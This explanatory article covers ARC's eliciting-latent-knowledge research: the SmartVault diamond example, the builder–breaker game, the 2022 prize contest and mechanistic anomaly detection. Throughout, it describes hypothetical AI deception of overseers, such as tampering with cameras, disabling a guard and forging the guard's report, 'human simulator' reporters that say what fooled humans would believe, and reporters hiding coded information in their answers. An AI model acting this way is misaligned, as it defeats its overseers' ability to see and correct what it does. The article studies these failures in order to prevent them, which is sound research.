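# The ELK SmartVault as a running example in alignment research

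## What is the SmartVault, and what problem does it stand for?

The SmartVault is an imaginary building in which an AI protects a diamond from theft. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021. The report is about a problem in alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. The problem, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to train an AI to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its human overseers cannot see. The report uses the diamond to make this problem concrete and returns to it in most of its arguments.

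Alignment researchers often describe their field as pre-paradigmatic. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a science in its normal periods depends on a "paradigm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm, among other things, supplies scientists with puzzles to solve. Alignment has no paradigm yet. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition from the alignment theory group Dovetail, describes a field with no generally agreed set of concepts, theories or methods. An author in such a field cannot assume that readers already share a picture of the problem or agree on what would solve it.

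### The vault and its AI

The building has many sensors and actuators, and the right combination of actions can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so they train an AI to do it. The core of this AI is a predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the building might take, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. A search then goes through many possible action sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good.

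A person could follow some of these action sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, and those are the reason for having the AI. People can't check the complicated ones directly. They can check only the part of the predicted result that the camera would show.

Some of the complicated plans may replace the diamond with a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The search scores plans by how the predicted video looks, so such a plan does as well as one that stops the thief. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI in that version could easily stop him, but its training has only ever rewarded pictures of a safe diamond, so it is rewarded just as well if it lets him tape up the photograph.

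Christiano and colleagues call the scenario a simplified caricature. They worry about a much more powerful AI whose plans lead to futures that look fine on every sensor, with happy people in view, but are catastrophic off screen.

### What the predictor "knows"

Suppose a plan covers the lens with the photograph at noon and the thief takes the diamond at one o'clock. At two, the camera still shows a diamond, as the predictor forecast. If the predictor had modeled the theft but not the photograph, it would have forecast an empty pedestal. If it had modeled neither, it would have got this video right by luck, but it would be wrong on every plan with a theft and no photograph. A predictor that is accurate across many plans must therefore carry information about the tampering somewhere in its computation.

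"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses "knows" in this sense, keeping the quotation marks, and relies on informal signs of knowledge rather than a formal definition. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking helps make the model's predictions accurate. Another is that the model can predict how people use phrases like "still in the room", so a wrong answer can't be blamed on misunderstanding the question.

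The owner could install more cameras, perhaps watching one another, or send in a guard to look. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers extra sensors sensible but does not want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, including the guard. In the worst version, the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. That may never happen, but the paper seeks training methods that work even in the worst case. It also objects to the situation itself, in which the owner would be buying ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that was supposed to protect it. Refusing to build such an AI would also avoid the danger, but if searching for incomprehensible plans turns out to be very effective, the paper expects strong incentives for someone to build one anyway.

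They propose asking the AI whether the diamond is still in the room. If its answer drew on what the predictor had computed, people could discard every plan that gets a "no" without understanding how the theft worked. Cotra explained to a reader in the comments on ARC's announcement of the report that the robber's technology may be beyond human understanding, as long as humans can understand the outcome.

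### Two reporters that fit the same data

The predictor outputs video, so it needs an extra part, called the reporter, to answer questions. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the predictor's computation as having two stages, one that works out what is going on and one that turns the result into a video. The reporter is a second output attached after the first stage, so it has access to everything computed there.

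Training the reporter is awkward because nobody has reliable answers for the complicated plans, which are the ones people need help with. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents a baseline strategy as the first thing to try: train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so that people can tell exactly what happened from the video and the actions. If it tampers with a sensor, anyone would notice. People answer questions about these videos, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The hope is that it will then generalise and answer truthfully about the hard cases as well. The paper treats this as plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and putting that understanding into human language might be the most natural way to answer.

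But a different reporter would do equally well in training. To describe it, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and their dependencies. The two nets may have different variables. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have one variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

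The *direct translator* is the intended reporter. It finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space, checks which human category its location falls under, and answers accordingly. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to compute what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters agree whenever people can tell what happened. When a plan would fool people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

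To see how this affects training, suppose we use 1,000 training videos, first with every label correct and then with 10 labels wrong. A stronger AI later proposes 100 new plans, of which 80 keep the diamond safe and 20 end in thefts that no human could detect from the video.

| Invented example | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 videos, all labelled correctly | 0 errors | 0 errors |
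| The same videos, 10 of them mislabelled | 10 "errors" | 0 errors |
| 100 new plans, 20 undetectable thefts | flags 20 | flags 0 |

With perfect labels, both reporters fit the data equally well, so gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step to reduce its errors, could arrive at either one. With 10 bad labels, the human simulator fits better. Suppose that in those 10 videos a good fake stood on the pedestal and the labellers took it for the diamond. The direct translator correctly answers "no" all ten times, but training counts each answer as an error. The human simulator reproduces the labellers' mistakes, so it isn't penalised. It then approves all 100 new plans and is right in 80 cases. Its answers add nothing to what people would have concluded from the video, so the search is as likely as before to choose a plan in which the diamond is stolen.

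Christiano and colleagues spend most of the report on the tie, which even perfect labels would not break, and leave bad labels to an appendix. They see several promising ways to handle labelling mistakes, such as counting an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that it is, or finding the few videos that have an outsized influence on what the reporter learns. A built-in bias in training towards the direct translator would also outweigh a small number of mistakes. They estimate that a reporter that needed only 10,000 examples could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

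### Why a diamond?

Whether a diamond is in a room is a plain question of fact. Answering it doesn't require a view on what people value, what the AI is "trying" to do, or whether it is "lying". We therefore don't need a theory of honesty to recognize when a training method has failed. It has failed if the pedestal is empty, the predictor's computation reflects that, and the reporter still answers that the diamond is there.

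"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" preserves this clarity by sticking to central cases. Its standard undetectable robbery is a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with the original. It sets aside a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years. People who knew every fact about the slow swap could disagree about whether the result is the same diamond, so neither answer would show that a reporter was dishonest. The paper calls the restricted problem "narrow" ELK. Xu defended the restriction in the comments on ARC's announcement. He wanted correct answers about the diamond no matter how alien the rest of the world became, and he did not think finding them would take further deliberation. Some readers doubted that the distinction stays so clear.

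In one of the report's examples, someone secretly replaces a chair, one tiny piece at a time, between 7:05 and 7:06. People could disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it would be false to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The report's goal is a reporter that can distinguish the ordinary explanation for what the camera shows from every other explanation.

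That is also why the authors think such a modest question could matter. If the AI were protecting people instead of a diamond, the camera might show someone living a normal, happy life because that is really happening, because the camera is pointed at a moving picture, or because the people in view are actors. An AI that reliably kept people safe in the ordinary sense would let them leave the hard questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. The authors think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough for this, though they only sketch the argument.

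### Older statements of the problem

Diamonds had already served as an example in alignment research. In *Diamond maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), one of the first people to work on alignment, asked how one would write a program that, given vast computing power, makes as much diamond as possible. He picked diamond because it has a crisp definition, carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, so any remaining difficulty could not come from the complexity of human values. Christiano commented under the page that it seemed "a good example to have at hand".

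Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* contains most of the SmartVault story. It describes an AI that predicts its webcam's output well. There is no general rule for identifying diamonds in whatever internal representation produces those predictions. If the programmers reward pictures of diamonds instead, the AI can take control of the webcam and show itself those pictures.

The earliest write-up of the problem known to Christiano and colleagues is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of states an agent uses to model the world. If a programmer defines the agent's goal as a utility function *U* on the states of one ontology, O₀, and the agent then adopts a better ontology, O₁, the goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc's remedy is a map φ from O₁ to O₀, so that the agent can score a new state by translating it and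 then applying *U*. He chooses φ and a second map from O₀ to O₁ so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible, both in how states change after an action and in what the agent's sensors register.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the right-hand end of the new corridor to the right-hand end of the old one, so the agent kept its goal. Christiano and colleagues point out that the method fails when a camera has been tampered with. If someone has rigged the sensors so that the room looks to a human exactly like a room with a safe diamond, the two models agree best when φ translates the rigged room as "the diamond is safe". They add that de Blanc never claimed to solve the worst case.

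The problem of bad labels also has a precedent in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. A person presses a button whenever a strawberry is on a pedestal, and an AI learns "strawberry" from the button presses. One day the person slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf. A theory of what makes the button go down explains that press, which no theory of strawberries does, so it fits the data better. An AI that learned this theory would accept a plastic strawberry. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) generalizes the problem. People care about things they infer and never observe directly, such as whether a stranger is really happy, and Wentworth asks which features of the world, or of another model of it, correspond to those things. In his example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds, asks for a ranking, and may learn that the person mainly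 objects to mass graves being in the news.

The report acknowledges these predecessors and asks readers who find ELK important to give significant credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who took up ontology identification long before. A later reviewer of ARC's announcement thought that the wider audience underrated how old the problem was, and praised the authors for "excellent packaging". The report claims to discuss the problem, possible approaches to it and why it seems hard more precisely than earlier work did. It covers only questions as straightforward as whether a sensor has been tampered with, while earlier writers often dwelt on edge cases. It also states the problem for a model trained by gradient descent, with less confidence than earlier work that the model's insides would resemble a recognisable model of the world. The authors considered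 the title "narrow ontology identification" but dropped it, partly because they wanted a name that would mean more to people who work in machine learning.

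## How does the builder–breaker game use the example?

Christiano and colleagues describe a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest one. The baseline strategy and the human simulator that defeats it make up one round. The report contains several more rounds, nearly all set in the SmartVault.

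### The rules

A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. In the baseline round, this was to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. In the baseline round, the predictor and the humans reasoned with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get in that world, such as the direct translator.
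4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead, such as the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. They can ask for more details and look for a contradiction in them, or argue that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, play returns to step 2, where the breaker looks for another test case. If the breaker wins, play returns to step 1 and the builder needs a new strategy. Before that happens, the builder often gets a chance to revise the reporter described in step 3, perhaps with an idea taken from the breaker's bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues hope to end up with a strategy that works on paper and is ready for experiments. Failing that, they hope to find a test case that defeats every strategy they can think of and makes them doubt that ELK is possible.

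The breaker only has to fill in the parts of the world that matter. Who is president in 2024 has no bearing on whether a reporter is honest, so the test case leaves it out. But the breaker does have to show three things about the bad answer:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
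- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question should concern something concrete that people can easily understand, and the case should not be a borderline one.
- **The model knows better.** The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while answering that the event didn't happen.

A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake meets all three conditions. There is no formal definition of knowledge, so human judgement settles any dispute. Christiano and colleagues find this unsatisfying, but they think existing strategies fail so clearly that the lack of a definition hardly matters yet.

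Breakers can also counter many strategies with a counterexample in which the model does exactly what training rewards. The human simulator is one such counterexample. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules of a contest built on the game, the Alignment Research Center advises entrants to expect counterexamples of this kind.

### Why the moves can be informal

The builder usually starts with a loose idea, such as labelling only the videos that people feel sure about, which could lead to many different training strategies. The breaker tries to defeat all of these strategies at once. If that is too hard, the builder adds details, which gives the breaker more to attack. Usually both sides can tell who will win long before either has been fully precise. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician leaving a proof informal because they expect they could formalise it if necessary.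 If the players tried and failed to make a vague counterexample precise, they would conclude that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* carries out this exercise once, in an appendix that moves the problem from the vault to the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor models every cell. The humans see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they infer objects, such as a five-cell pattern that drifts diagonally, from how the counts change. The direct translator answers whether one of these objects is at some location by checking the predictor's cells for the pattern. The human simulator works out what a human would infer from the counts alone.

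Writing both reporters as pseudocode lets us compare their complexity. As the objects get larger, the direct translator has to store larger patterns of cells, while the human rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. A training method that favoured simple reporters would eventually produce the human simulator.

Christiano pointed out a limit to the comparison with mathematics in *My research methodology* (2021), an earlier essay on the same way of working. A computer scientist who says, "Suppose the network consists of two dense clusters with two links between them," could list every point and link if challenged. Nobody can list everything in a story about the world, so the computer scientist has better grounds for judging what counts as a hard case. Christiano thought this was usually a difference of degree, since theorists rarely write out the whole network either.

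### Three attempts at better data

In the baseline strategy, every label comes from someone watching the video. The builder next proposes getting labels from someone who knows more. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels what happened.

Suppose people could think of 100 software vulnerabilities in the vault's camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan that exploits number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer makes the same mistake, so training penalizes it for disagreeing with the operator's label. The direct translator answers correctly, as long as the predictor detected the tampering.

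The breaker replies with a better human simulator, a reporter that uses only human concepts but checks for all 100 vulnerabilities. A human could think of the operator's trick, and the observer would have understood it if the operator had explained it, so this reporter finds number 9. It misses a trick only when the predictor misses it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so no training example favours the direct translator. The two reporters give different answers later, when the AI uses a fact about transistors that people don't know to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. Human concepts don't cover this attack, so the human simulator answers that all is well.

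The vault's numbered vulnerabilities make it easy to see how two equally clever people can reach different conclusions about one video. But the breaker's reply depends on reasoning as well as possible with human concepts, which is vague in a story about a camera. In a Bayes net, it means computing how likely each value of every human variable is, given the video and the actions. Christiano and colleagues note that this is impossible to do perfectly. For example, an operator could encrypt a piece of text, and an equally clever observer would take exponentially long to recover it. The breaker therefore needs only a simulator that does the best it can.

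If people lack the concepts to understand some attacks, the builder can try to supply those concepts. AI assistants could help people run experiments, consider arguments and learn new things, which the report calls "doing science". The operator could then use attacks that no unaided person would have thought of, and a reporter limited to the old human concepts would get them wrong. Several proposals aim to train such assistants safely, mostly by giving them only tasks that break down into pieces small enough for a person to check. None is complete, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they work.

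The breaker replies that science and gradient descent may need different amounts of compute to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent arrived at the predictor's model because it predicts well, whether or not people can follow it, while science improves human understanding through changes that people do follow. A more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less compute to train than a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK must add only a small amount to the compute used to train the original AI, so people may never acquire some of the predictor's concepts within that budget. A reporter that simulates the best-informed humans will miss any attack that depends on those concepts.

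The builder could win this round by showing that people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues don't see how to show this. Whenever the builder asks whether people could discover some feature of the world by some method, the breaker can answer "no", and the builder then has to find a contradiction in those answers. The argument rests on this comparison between science and gradient descent. The diamond plays no part in it, and the Bayes nets only illustrate it.

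The builder then proposes that people use gradient descent themselves. In a speculative method called imitative generalisation, they search possible changes to the human Bayes net for the one that lets people predict the videos best. People adopt the new net, operate the vault with its help and label the results. Ideally, they would learn about transistors without changing their ideas of "diamond" and "robber".

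The breaker replies with *ontology mismatch*. The net that predicts best may have no variables for diamonds or robbers. Or it may keep those variables but change what they mean, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted such a net could predict the whole video and still not know how to label anything else.

In a simple mismatch, people think in terms of solid objects and the AI models the world as atoms. An AI might also predict events using alien principles of sociology that don't refer to individuals' beliefs or desires. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which people wouldn't recognise the AI's concepts as concepts. They point to large language models, which contain some computations that researchers can recognise and many that they can't.

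People might still make sense of the strange net by studying it, much as we might if aliens who were simulating our universe gave us their code and the program that turns it into video. Working out the code from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching its parts to familiar things might take only a few. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not accept this as an answer until someone can describe how people would recognise the right match for any net the breaker proposes. By this point the argument depends almost entirely on the Bayes net, since the camera and the diamond are the same as before and the strategy fails because of which variables the new net contains.

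### A penalty for relying on late steps

These failures lead Christiano and colleagues to conclude that better labels are not enough, so the builder starts to penalise reporters for how they compute their answers. Penalising complexity fails when the predictor's net is so large that a reporter that translates it must be more complex than one that simulates a person. Penalising computing time looks more promising, but a large enough net can make translation slow too.

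The builder's next proposal relies on the order in which the predictor computes events. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips after he has gone. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips, because that determines what a person watching the video will believe. So the builder penalizes each reporter for all the computation that went into whatever it reads from the predictor. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation, so the reporter can't reduce it by reading only the earliest steps and redoing the rest itself.

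The breaker responds with a reporter that can stop sooner than the direct translator. This reporter answers "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or a human will believe that it is. Suppose the predictor takes 100 steps to produce a video. By step 20 it is clear what a human will believe, and by step 40 it is clear what happens to the diamond.

| Invented example | Human simulator | Direct translator | Breaker's reporter |
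| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training video, diamond safe | "yes" at step 100 | "yes" at step 40 | "yes" at step 20 |
| Undetectable theft | "yes" at step 100 | "no" at step 40 | "yes" at step 20 |

All three reporters are right about the training video, so the penalty favours the breaker's reporter, which stops first. In the theft in the bottom row, a very careful robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if he can do it undetected. Once he has tampered, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already clear that no human will believe it happened. The breaker's reporter answers "yes" at that moment. The AI's own plan could include the same tampering, perhaps because no other kind of tampering gets a "yes" from this reporter.

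The breaker wins this round by using the story. The Bayes net has earlier and later variables, and it is so large that every extra step takes a lot of computation. But the breaker also needs a reason why a human's belief could be determined before the fact it is about, and the robber's plan provides one.

New strategies must still handle old counterexamples. To win a prize in the contest, a strategy had to work in a world with all the difficult features found so far, or show that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center's rules list features such as a predictor whose neural net is vast but has a short description, and tampering that no later action could reveal.

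### Is the Bayes net too simple?

Christiano and colleagues agree that no real AI will reason purely by inference in a Bayes net. They expect a messy mixture of heuristics, correlations, deduction and methods nobody has thought of. Their first defence of the Bayes-net predictor is that, under the rules of the game, a strategy loses if it fails on any possible predictor, however unlikely. A Bayes net is a plausible way to reason about some parts of the world some of the time, and neither logic nor physics rules out a predictor that works this way.

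*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also argues that the test case is relevant to real systems. A messy predictor would probably do something like Bayes-net inference alongside everything else, so a solution would have to handle it anyway. It would also be strange if a method that worked on realistic predictors failed on a simple one for which we can describe what an honest reporter would do. In *My research methodology*, Christiano adds that he hasn't seen any alignment scheme that needs the model to be complicated in order to work.

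Messiness might still allow a method to work on larger models before it fails. As a caricature, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters and for messy AIs with up to a trillion, because most of a messy AI's parameters would be doing something else.

ARC has tried other simple test cases, including predictors that deduce conclusions from premises, and found that similar counterexamples apply. If a strategy survived all of these, the researchers would move on to messier systems and eventually to experiments. But the defence based on the game's rules will persuade only readers who accept that a strategy must work in the worst case.

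### Why insist on the worst case?

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later essay on the method, calls any counterexample under this standard "fair game, no matter how improbable". Christiano and colleagues adopt the standard mainly because they fear running out of time. An alignment method that relies on people outsmarting an AI may work until AI reaches roughly human level and fail soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning. If progress is fast, there might be no time to develop a replacement.

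Christiano still makes this case for working ahead. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He expects that efforts to buy time would then gain months or years, during which immediate threats would take up much of people's attention. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes its current attempt to estimate, from a model's internal workings, how often the model would fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to turn up in tests.

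The worst-case standard also makes the research quicker. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. The players can use simple, extreme examples, because a worst-case solution would have to handle those too. They can try many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and they can consider AIs much more capable than any they could experiment on.

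Christiano and colleagues have heard from many machine-learning researchers that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback. They largely agree, but think counterexamples provide enough feedback, much as proofs do in mathematics and experiments do in science. Both players make only moves they believe they could make precise, so they rarely get stuck arguing about whether a counterexample really defeats a strategy.

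This feedback can show that a strategy fails in some imaginable world, but not how likely that world is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that the method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. ARC also did not assume that a worst-case solution exists, and Christiano put the chance at perhaps 50%. He expected practical work to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude, even if the theory produced a really good algorithm.

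### Earlier versions of the method

In *My research methodology*, Christiano alternates between inventing an alignment algorithm and inventing a story about how it fails. In one story, which is close to the SmartVault example, the AI chooses a plan to secretly gather resources and hack the cameras so that they show a convincing but false picture.

A builder's objection can defeat one version of a story but not a revised one. In another story, an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, and people can't find the things they care about among the atoms. Christiano noticed that such a simulation was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the story worked again once he replaced the simulation with a model that was simpler and more alien than the human one. He set a low bar for such stories, writing in the comments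 that he considers a story "basically plausible until proven implausible".

He compared this stage of alignment research to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually developed formal definitions of security. The ELK report kept his method almost unchanged, but assigned its two halves to a builder and a breaker and used the SmartVault as the setting for most of their arguments.

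The other forerunner is Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2015. He argued that an AI may behave well until its abilities pass some threshold and then behave badly, in some cases without having planned to. In those cases, inspecting its thoughts beforehand wouldn't reveal the problem, so researchers have to foresee it. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as related, but say they are more interested in the day-to-day process of research than in the philosophy behind it. They are also more open to strange counterexamples, and they don't claim that their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI.

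A comment on the Arbital page objected that researchers often hadn't explicitly modeled the predicted problems. For example, nobody had clearly described a situation in which our poor understanding of self-referential reasoning would lead to catastrophe. The commenter thought such a description would help show whether the problem was critical and what exactly it was. In the builder–breaker game, the breaker has to provide such a description in every round.

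## Did the example help people work on the problem?

In early 2022 ARC ran a contest that paid people outside the organization to play the builder. The contest is the main evidence on whether the SmartVault and the game helped others work on ELK. Later researchers have also used the SmartVault, or parts of it, in experiments and proofs.

### The contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies. Even without solving the problem, an entry won at least $5,000 if the breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat it. The top prize was for a strategy that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or would take a new idea to break.

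ARC wanted people to understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so it paid for good ideas even if it already knew them. It promised, under the heading "Ask dumb questions!", to do its best to answer every clarifying question, and entrants could email a rough outline to find out whether they were on the right track. It also paid four people for earlier proposals: David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000). New entries then had to address the counterexamples to these proposals as well as those already listed.

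ARC first planned to judge entries until the end of January and reserved the right to stop earlier. One reader objected that this made it risky to spread the work over several weeks. The final deadline was February 15.

By mid-January, 25 people had sent in 30 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 in prizes. The center received 197 proposals in all and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

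That is about one prize for every six proposals, so a fair number of outsiders learned the game well enough to make a proposal that required a new counterexample. There is less evidence that they found new research directions. Nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Some convergence was likely, since everyone started from the same report and worked examples.

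### A winning idea and its counterexample

When the video can't reveal a theft, the direct translator's answers still vary with what happened to the diamond, unlike the human simulator's. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter can get that reward by choosing at random among the worlds a human would think consistent with the video, using the predictor's internal state as the source of randomness. The Alignment Research Center had already published this counterexample, so the best of these entries received honorable mentions.

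A stronger proposal rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI. The second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs). A true description of the room should help with this, while randomly chosen answers would be hard to use, especially for an AI with little computing power.

The breaker replies that the reporter could use its answers as a code, for example by hiding information in the choice between two sentences that mean the same thing. Entrants blocked this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The breaker then needs questions that the available evidence can't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. If the reporter answers 20 independent yes-or-no questions about it, those answers can carry 20 bits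 of information about the predictor's state without contradicting anything a human can observe.

The builder could ban questions about the Moon, but when tampering is possible, the video also leaves many facts about the vault undetermined, including whether anyone tampered with the camera. The reporter would then choose its answer to that question to encode other information. ARC wasn't sure that such a code would always be feasible to compute, but it could imagine cases where it was. It counted the code's feasibility as a substantial new assumption about the world, so it awarded these entries prizes.

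People also got ideas for strategies from the vault example. In one, a robber puts up a screen that shows a film of the safe diamond. He takes one second on his first attempt and halves the time on each attempt after that, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames of video. The direct translator treats the ninth and tenth attempts almost identically, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine and safe in the tenth. Entrants proposed penalizing a reporter for jumps like this when the predictor's state has hardly changed. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the world it describes.

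### What participants reported

Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, publicly urged people to enter even if they would never work there. He thought it was much easier to attempt one move in a game, with several earlier moves to copy, than to face an overwhelming open problem or an ill-defined goal. The field was also young enough that entrants needed little background reading. Trying to make a move helped him find good questions, such as why some very basic strategies wouldn't work. The authors had expected readers to work this out for themselves, but after he asked, they changed the draft to explain it.

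Karnofsky warned that nearly everyone would find the game time-consuming, difficult and confusing, and he expected most players to spend over half their time trying to understand the rules. He had almost no formal technical education, but he had discussed AI at length with Christiano and others. He spent 20 to 30 hours on the game, about half of them before he had a proposal he thought could win. The Alignment Research Center would have given him $15,000 if his seat on the board hadn't made him ineligible. He wasn't excited about his proposals as progress on alignment, but he had wanted to understand why the problem was hard, and he thought he had managed that.

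The time other people spent varied with their experience. One researcher with a strong background in alignment spent about five hours on the report and then one hour on a proposal and its counterexample. A manager at a charity took a week off to work on the problem and thought that most of the learning came in the first three days. The report's counterexamples to one family of ideas did not defeat the manager's strategy, but a very similar counterexample did.

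An ARC researcher suggested judging people's aptitude for alignment research by how long they took to produce a proposal. The researcher said that someone with a technical degree and no background in alignment who produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours would be a "pretty good fit", but that failing to do so wouldn't show that someone was a bad fit. Karnofsky said the contest's main purpose was to find people to hire.

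Entrants also seem to have built on one another's work. Dalrymple estimated that he would have been half as likely to come up with his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested that ARC give a quarter of his prize to Viteri. Viteri later won $10,000 for his own proposal.

One of the three people who later reviewed ARC's announcement of the report had entered the contest soon after moving to Berkeley. ELK was a main topic of conversation among alignment researchers there that January and February, and people held weekend retreats about it and compared training strategies over lunch. The reviewer thought this shared language had helped newcomers find collaborators, and described a friend who came to Berkeley to work on ELK, stayed, and later joined the AI company Anthropic. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more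 than 500.

Another reviewer praised the report for getting many people to think about the same thing at the same time, which gave them a better idea of how fast such research moves. The third reviewer had rarely seen a technical text on alignment draw so much engagement, but had given up reading it after a few pages.

All of this is testimony, mostly from people who took part and were glad they did. There is no comparison group, because nobody offered the same money for work on an abstract version of the problem, without the diamond or the game. The closest comparison is the AI Alignment Prize, an earlier contest for alignment work in general. Its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to LessWrong, the forum that hosted it. But the last round, which closed at the end of 2018, offered only $20,000 in prizes, according to Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement*. ELK's larger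 turnout may be due as much to the money and to three more years of growing interest in AI as to the SmartVault.

### ARC's forecasts and its change of plan

Christiano had put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The report also included an optimistic forecast of significant progress within a year, either on a solution or on understanding why the problem is hard. When Mark Xu answered questions about the Alignment Research Center's contest results, he thought this forecast was on track. He wrote that after about nine months of work, ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't hit a fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of a full worst-case solution at about one in three.

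In November 2022, eleven months after the report, ARC had neither a solution nor a proof that one was impossible, but it did have a new plan. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* opens with the same diamond, now watched by several cameras, and focuses on why the model predicts that the diamond will appear on them.

The plan starts from a set of trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Researchers would look for an explanation, in terms of the model's computation, of why it predicts a diamond in those cases, then check whether the same explanation applies to a new input. Suppose the usual explanation is that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because he copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom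 for atom, because the original atoms didn't stay in place.

Let *f*(*x*) be a number that measures some property of the model's output on input *x*, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will look safe. Let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input *x*\*, ARC wants to know how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that normally make *f* vary. If much of it comes from something new, people should be suspicious. This method doesn't require translating the model's concepts into human ones, which is a large change from the original search for a reporter that answers questions.

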